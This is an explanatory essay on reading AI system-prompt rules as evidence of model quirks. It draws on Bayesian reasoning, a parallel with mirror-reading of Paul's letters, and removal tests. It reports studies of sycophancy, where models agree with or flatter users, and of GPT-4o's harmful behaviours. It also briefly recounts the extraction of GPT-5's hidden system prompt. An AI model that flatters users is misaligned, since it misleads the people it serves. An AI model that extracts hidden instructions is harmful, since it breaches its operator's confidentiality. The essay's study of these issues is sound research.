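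A new rule can also accompany a new feature, because a developer has to tell a model about a new ability even if the model has no habit that gets in the way. According to nilenso, Codex had supported parallel tool calls for only a few months by February 2026, and OpenAI's first instructions on them were insistent, including "Batch everything". OpenAI cut these instructions to one line with GPT-5.2, and nilenso suspects that OpenAI had begun to reward newer models for parallel calls. The timing fits, but OpenAI's standard prompt for the next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, contains a long passage on parallel reading, so the cut was weak evidence that training had solved the problem.

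**Use for one model only** makes it clear which model led to the rule. If three models share a prompt and only one of them led to the rule, a reader who can't tell which one must divide the 71% among them, leaving about 24% each. Anthropic's word limits for Opus 4.7 had this problem, but its later rule against "mannered devices" did not, because Anthropic gave that rule to Opus 5 alone.

**Agreement between independent companies** can strengthen a claim more than any other feature. Suppose the claim is that two companies' models share a habit, with a prior of 20%. A company writing independently would have the rule 30% of the time if the habit exists and 3% of the time if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 10. If both companies wrote their rules independently, the ratios multiply to 100 and the probability rises to 96%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the second company copied its rule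 from the first. It would then have the rule 65% of the time if the habit exists and 51.5% of the time if it doesn't, a ratio of only 1.26. The second rule now raises the probability from 71% to only 76%. The near-identical sentences about parallel tool calls in Anthropic's documentation and Cursor's prompt matter so much because they may be a sign of copying.

**Repetition** is weaker evidence of a quirk than it looks. If developers repeat 40% of their rules against real quirks and 20% of their other rules, repetition raises the probability that the model has the quirk from 71% to 83%. If they repeat rules mainly because separate teams write separate parts of the prompt, the two shares will be about equal and repetition adds no evidence. **Capitals** are probably weaker evidence than repetition. Askell uses them for their effect on the model, and other developers use them for safety and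 legal limits that perhaps no model has broken. If 50% of the rules against real quirks and 40% of the others have capitals, the probability rises from 71% to 76%.

On these figures, the probability of a quirk would be about 86% for a rule with both capitals and repetition, if the two clues were independent. They often aren't, because a frustrated engineer or a nervous lawyer may use both at once.

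### A parallel from the study of Paul's letters

Willison reads system prompts much as New Testament scholars have long read the apostle Paul's letters. Paul wrote to early Christian churches partly to correct them, and only his side of the correspondence survives. Jay Smith, writing in DTS Voice, compares this to hearing one end of a telephone conversation. Scholars try to recover the other end by "mirror-reading", which treats whatever Paul condemns as a clue to what his readers thought and did.

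In 1987 John Barclay proposed rules for doing this carefully. His test case was Paul's letter to the Galatians, which attacks people who wanted non-Jewish converts to accept circumcision. *Galatians 1–2 Without a Mirror* (Hardin, 2014) lists the seven criteria and describes how Barclay rated each conclusion on a scale from virtually certain to incredible. Most of the criteria have a close counterpart in system prompts.

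| Barclay's criterion | Counterpart in a system prompt |
|---|---|
| Type of utterance | Whether the line is a ban, a preference or a fact |
| Tone | Capitals and words like "never" |
| Frequency | Repetition |
| Clarity | Whether the line has only one plausible meaning |
| Unfamiliarity | Oddness |
| Consistency | Whether several lines fit the same habit |
| Historical plausibility | Whether similar models are known to behave this way |

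The last criterion serves as the prior, and the others affect the likelihood ratio. In a review of *Obeying the Truth*, Barclay's book on Galatians, Carson explains that an unfamiliar topic may reveal a local problem of special importance. The goblin rule was so informative for the same reason. Tone and frequency are probably better evidence in Paul's letters than in system prompts, because Paul was one man writing to people he knew, while several teams may add to a system prompt without reading one another's work.

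Barclay also warned against choosing evidence selectively, over-interpreting it, mishandling polemics, and seizing on particular words. Sumney (2024), in *Paul and His Opponents*, illustrates the problem with polemics. Paul wrote that his rivals in Galatia promoted circumcision only to avoid persecution, but Sumney doubts that this was their sole motive. Paul wanted to turn his readers against these people, so he had no reason to describe them fairly. Sumney puts more trust in passages where Paul is calmly teaching. Similarly, an engineer's dry note about a reported fault is better evidence of a quirk than a rule in capitals, which someone wrote to change the model's behavior.

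A rule can forbid something that nobody was doing. Paul told the Thessalonians to avoid sexual immorality, and a mirror-reader might conclude that they were resisting his teaching on it. Hardin points out that Paul might instead have written this because his Jewish faith closely connected belief in one God with sexual conduct. If he would have told almost any church the same thing, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it is for a routine ban on malicious code. Barclay designed his method for disputes over false teaching, so *Mirror-Reading Moral Issues in Paul's Letters* (Gupta, 2011) adapts it to moral instructions and uses this passage as one of two test cases.

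Sumney insists on studying each letter separately before looking for connections. Paul wrote 1 and 2 Corinthians to the same church less than five years apart, but the first deals with internal problems and the second with rival teachers who had since arrived. Comparing the prompts of successive models requires the same care. Sumney also describes Walter Schmithals, a 1960s scholar who held that Paul's opponents were always gnostics (believers in salvation through secret knowledge). Where Paul didn't argue against gnostics, Schmithals said he hadn't yet recognised them. Someone who sees no rule against a habit and assumes the developer hasn't noticed the habit yet is making the same mistake.

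Barclay's criteria haven't ended the disagreements, even about Galatians. Early in the letter, Paul insists that his authority comes from God and asks whether he is trying to please people. Barclay thought it virtually certain that opponents had attacked Paul's authority. Hardin objects that this reasoning is circular, because scholars read the passage as defensive only if they already assume an attack. Hardin thinks Paul was contrasting himself with his rivals to win the Galatians back, and could have written the same words even if no one had accused him.

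Hardin says the question is whether an attack explains the passage better than a reading that doesn't assume one, which is the comparison Bayes' rule requires. The two scholars have the same text but disagree about how likely Paul was to write it if no one had attacked him. Readers of system prompts face the same difficulty when they estimate how often a developer would write a rule without having seen the habit, and the calculation depends on that estimate.

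## How can a suspected quirk be tested?

Anyone who can edit a prompt can delete the rule and count how often the habit appears. They then don't have to guess how often developers write needless rules.

### Removing the rule and counting

The tester sends the same requests to the same model with and without the rule, keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged. Swapping whole prompts, as Sriraman and Breunig did with Claude Opus 4.5, can't show what a single line does.

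The tester should decide what to count before reading any answers. To test for a goblin quirk, the tester might count every answer that mentions a goblin or gremlin when the user hasn't. A tester who picks a word after reading the answers can almost always find one that is more common in one set by chance.

Suppose the habit appears in 96 of 400 answers without the rule (24%) and in 12 of 400 with it (3%). The difference is 21 percentage points. A repeat of the test would give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin of error is:

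1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 400 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 400) ≈ 0.045

That is 4.5 points, so the rule probably reduces the habit by between 16.5 and 25.5 points.

A few tries are not enough to rule out a quirk. If a habit appears in 24% of answers, there is about a 6% chance that ten answers will all lack it. For a habit that appears in 2%, the chance is 82%.

The margin of 4.5 points assumes 400 different requests. If the tester sends 40 requests ten times each, the answers to any one request will resemble each other, and the true margin could be twice as wide. For this reason, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a study of banned words that collected 16 answers to each prompt, calculated the uncertainty from the differences between prompts.

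The requests should be ordinary tasks like those that led to the complaints. The outside test of GPT-5.5 did not meet this standard, because its request was for the model's favourite word.

### What each result means

| Habit without the rule | Habit with the rule | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Rare | The model has the habit by default, and the rule reduces it |
| Common | Common | The model has the habit, and the rule doesn't work |
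| Rare | Rare | The model doesn't need the rule, or something else is preventing the habit |
| Rare | Common | The rule is causing the habit |

The invented example belongs in the first row. Claude Code's rule against "You're absolutely right" may belong in the second row, if the users who thought the rule had failed were correct.

The result is hardest to interpret when the habit appears in neither set. Even with no cases in 400 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75% (0.9925^400 ≈ 0.05). The requests also may not have been the kind that trigger the habit, or the rule may be left over from an earlier model.

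### Can a ban cause the habit?

Telling a model not to mention goblins could conceivably make it mention them more, because the ban itself puts the word "goblins" in the prompt. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

Rana tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with 2,500 prompts that each had one natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". Rana measured how likely the model was to give that word, then told it not to use the word and collected 40,000 answers. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when its original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%. Rana fitted a curve to the results, where *p* is the probability of the word without the ban:

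chance of breaking the ban = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76*p*))

The curve rises from 5% at *p* = 0 to 45% at *p* = 1, although individual prompts varied widely around it. An instruction fails more often when the model is strongly inclined to do the opposite, which is good evidence for part of Breunig's idea of fighting the weights.

Banning a word raised its probability in 27% of the prompts where the ban failed and in 13% of those where it worked. More often, a failed ban lowered the probability, but not by enough to keep the word out. Rana's task was also unusually hard, because the forbidden word was the best answer. A model can usually leave goblins out of an explanation without making it worse, so rules against verbal tics should work better than these bans did.

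*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had two open models play an Italian version of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using several related words listed on a card. Both models avoided the listed words far more often when they had seen the list. Gemma 3 4B avoided them on 34.0% of cards without the list and 91.2% with it. For gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, the figures were 24.7% and 72.2%. With reasoning switched on, it avoided them 97.4% of the time.

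The strongest evidence that bans backfire comes from *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave nine open models prompts containing "do not mention" and a word, followed by varying amounts of other text. The forbidden word became more likely right after the ban, especially if the text that followed was on a related topic. But the neutral prompts used for comparison left out the whole ban, including the word. Models tend to repeat words they have just read, and the study can't separate that effect from the effect of forbidding the word. Some of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, had also never been trained to follow instructions. In GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models tested, the forbidden word became little or no more likely.

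Newer models still have trouble with the word "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after they had answered the ordinary version correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. The open models repeated their answers more often when they had been more confident. These were trick questions, not system prompt rules, but the results also suggest that a strong inclination is hard to cancel with a negative.

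*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed instructions 9.3 percentage points less often when the instructions went against their usual way of writing code. It also suggests that models follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y".

A rule may also have less influence than later text in the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) looked at small models that repeat a tool call after it fails. A system prompt rule against repeating failed calls had almost no effect, multiplying the probability of a repeat by about 1.07, with a margin of error that included no change. A repeat was about 28 times more likely after the same call had failed twice than after one failure. A habit could build up over a long session in the same way, so a removal test for a coding agent should include long sessions as well as single questions.

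These studies suggest that the case in the last row of the table is possible but unlikely for a current assistant. A ban usually reduces the behaviour, and any that remains suggests a strong inclination towards it.

### Overlapping rules, substitutes and shorter answers

Another line in the prompt may have the same effect as the one the tester removed. If a tester had deleted only one of the two copies of the goblin rule, GPT-5.5's behavior might not have changed, and the tester could have wrongly concluded that the model had no goblin habit.

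*Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) shows how much the effects of instructions can overlap. With a full set of instructions, GPT-4.1-mini wrote an average of 454 characters of code per task, 587 fewer than the 1,041 it wrote without any. The researchers then removed one of the six categories of instructions at a time and measured how much longer the code became. The six effects add up to only about 325 characters, probably because the remaining categories had some of the same effect as the missing one.

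When several lines might affect the same habit, a tester can remove them all, then put them back one at a time. Asking the model which line matters is quicker but less reliable, so the tester still has to check its answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) checks such answers by removing each part of a prompt in turn and counting how often the model's response changes.

The count can also miss a substitute, as it would have if Askell had counted only "Certainly" when Claude switched to "Absolutely". Some substitutes are harder to spot. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that describes a kitchen without mentioning knives but still writes about cutting boards and chopping. In three open models, Ramnauth and Scassellati could detect the forbidden idea in the model's internal activity even when the word never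 appeared in the answer, and they found that the idea still influenced what the model wrote. If a model told not to mention goblins starts filling its explanations with wizards instead, a count of goblins will overstate how well the rule worked.

A ban can also reduce the count by making answers shorter. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under bans on things like commas, bullet points and the word "the". Judges who compared answers side by side rated those written under a ban 14–48% less comprehensive. Telling the most fragile model to skip openings like "Certainly!" made its answers 40% less comprehensive. None of the seven was a Claude model, so we can't assume that Anthropic's rule had the same effect.

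If a rule against mentioning goblins halved the length of each answer, it might roughly halve the mentions of goblins per answer without changing the model's tendency to bring them up. A tester can check for this by also counting mentions per thousand words. The tester can also replace the rule with a ban on something irrelevant, such as pelicans. If goblins become rarer under that ban too, the original rule's wording can't fully explain the drop.

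Damage to quality is easy to miss. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found a drop of only 3.5% when an automatic judge scored each answer separately, but a drop of 23% when the same judge compared answers in pairs.

### Hidden instructions in API calls

Programmers usually test a model's default behaviour by sending requests through the API with no system prompt, but the company may add instructions of its own. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, August 2025) reports that GPT-5, when asked through the API, gave the correct current date, a date it couldn't have learned in training. It also gave the right date when Willison's own system prompt told it to speak French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

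Tommy Hughes extracted what seemed to be GPT-5's hidden system prompt, which set answer length to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison couldn't confirm the wording but thought it was probably accurate, because similar text had leaked from ChatGPT before. A post on OpenAI's forum, *TO OPENAI*, quotes another part that told GPT-5 to avoid Markdown and tables unless someone asked for them. According to a later thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, the hidden prompt for GPT-5.2 also banned unrequested emojis, flattery and phrases like "Great question".

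The wording of these extracted texts is uncertain, but OpenAI has confirmed a simpler case. Replying in *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, the company acknowledged that it had added a sentence about the limits of the model's knowledge to GPT-4o mini's system messages and should have documented the addition.

Suppose someone tests GPT-5.2 for flattery with and without a rule against it, and finds little flattery either way. If the forum post is right, OpenAI had already told the model not to flatter people in both cases, so the test wouldn't show how the model behaves without any instruction. It would still show how much the tester's own rule added.

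Developers can't easily cancel the hidden text. The version quoted for GPT-5.2 allowed developers to override it, and GPT-5.2 used a different date when a developer supplied one, but GPT-5 mini kept using OpenAI's date. Asking the model for the date is a useful check because a correct answer shows that it is receiving extra text, though a wrong answer doesn't rule that out.

Companies can also change this text, or run experiments on their servers, without telling anyone. Anthropic had trouble reproducing a Claude Code bug in spring 2026 partly because two unrelated experiments were running. Testers should therefore alternate between requests with and without the rule. If they collect one set of responses on Monday and the other on Friday, a hidden change in between could look like an effect of the rule.

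### Products with a locked prompt

Users can't edit the system prompts of ChatGPT or claude.ai. They can copy a published or leaked prompt into the API and remove a line there, but the result may not apply to the product.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and their APIs within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the APIs. Adding versions of the companies' prompts circulating online didn't reliably remove the gap. Those prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies don't reveal whether the website and the API use exactly the same model.

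The gap can be much larger for behaviour than for accuracy. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-4o directed people to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API, where its harmful behaviours were nearly twice as intense. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way, so no simple correction would turn an API result into a result for the product.

Users can at least remove instructions they added themselves. *system prompts 2025* (2025) describes someone who complained that the Claude 4 models couldn't do even simple copyediting. He had pasted an old ChatGPT system prompt into Claude, and the prompt made the model write almost nothing.

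### From a default to its cause

A removal test can show that a model mentions goblins by default, but not how it learned to. The model might have picked up the habit from fantasy novels in pre-training, from example answers in fine-tuning, or from a reward.

One way to narrow down the source of a quirk is to compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at different stages of training. If a habit is rare in the base model (the model before post-training) and common after a particular stage, that stage probably produced it. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at words that researchers had already identified as overused by AI. Almost all of them were more common in Llama Instruct's output than in its base model's, and in an experiment, people preferred text containing them. Both findings point to human feedback as a cause, although the experiment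 doesn't show what Llama's own raters chose.

Sycophancy seems to start before post-training. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), the base model of OLMo-3 7B already scored 0.39 on a measure of sycophancy, while its Instruct version scored 0.50 and its Think version 0.68. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined a model's internals and found that most of the components that carry a user's opinion into the answer were already present in the base model, and that post-training strengthened them. Someone who saw only the finished model could easily have attributed all of its sycophancy to post-training.

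Because base models only continue text, researchers have to word prompts for them differently, and some of the measured difference may come from the wording. Researchers can guard against this by using many wordings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tests 13 checkpoints with 81 prompts for each question. One is the plain question, and the other 80 use 40 wordings to suggest either the right answer or a wrong one.

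Outsiders can make these comparisons only when a developer releases the checkpoints. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) lists three families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, with public checkpoints from several stages and public data for most of them. Anyone can also search these models' public training data for a habit.

Finding the habit in the training data doesn't prove that the data caused it. For example, the goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples may have come from answers that earlier models wrote. An audit of the rewards, like OpenAI's, can trace the habit closer to its origin, but usually only the developer can do one. Retraining the model without the suspected examples or reward would be a better test, but it is very expensive for a large model.

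Small open models are also imperfect substitutes for commercial ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) studied a construction that AI models overuse in Mandarin. Commercial models used it 2.38–8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing. The researchers gave the same prompts to 12 open checkpoints, and ten used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters. Because most of the open models didn't overuse the construction, comparing their training stages could reveal little about how the commercial models acquired the habit.

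### When no test is possible

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't, and they publish some of the results in system cards. Anthropic, for example, published a comparison of Claude Fable 5.1 with and without the claude.ai prompt in a system card. These results cover only the subjects the company chose to report.

Release notes can show that a developer noticed a habit in a particular model, as when Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as verbose at launch. If the notes don't mention a habit, we learn much less, because companies have little reason to list every flaw.

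Complete chat logs from users can show how often a suspected quirk appears, while screenshots include only the answers that someone found worth sharing. Logs from a different product can also help, as when Barron Roth found mentions of goblins in conversations with agents that ran GPT-5.5 outside Codex.

Logs can provide a rough removal test for a locked product if the developer changes the prompt without changing the model. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic told Claude Opus 5 to avoid stock phrases such as "worth noting". Anyone with enough claude.ai conversations from before and after that date could count how often "worth noting" appears in each period. They would need to compare similar kinds of conversation, and an unpublished change made on the same day could still mislead them.
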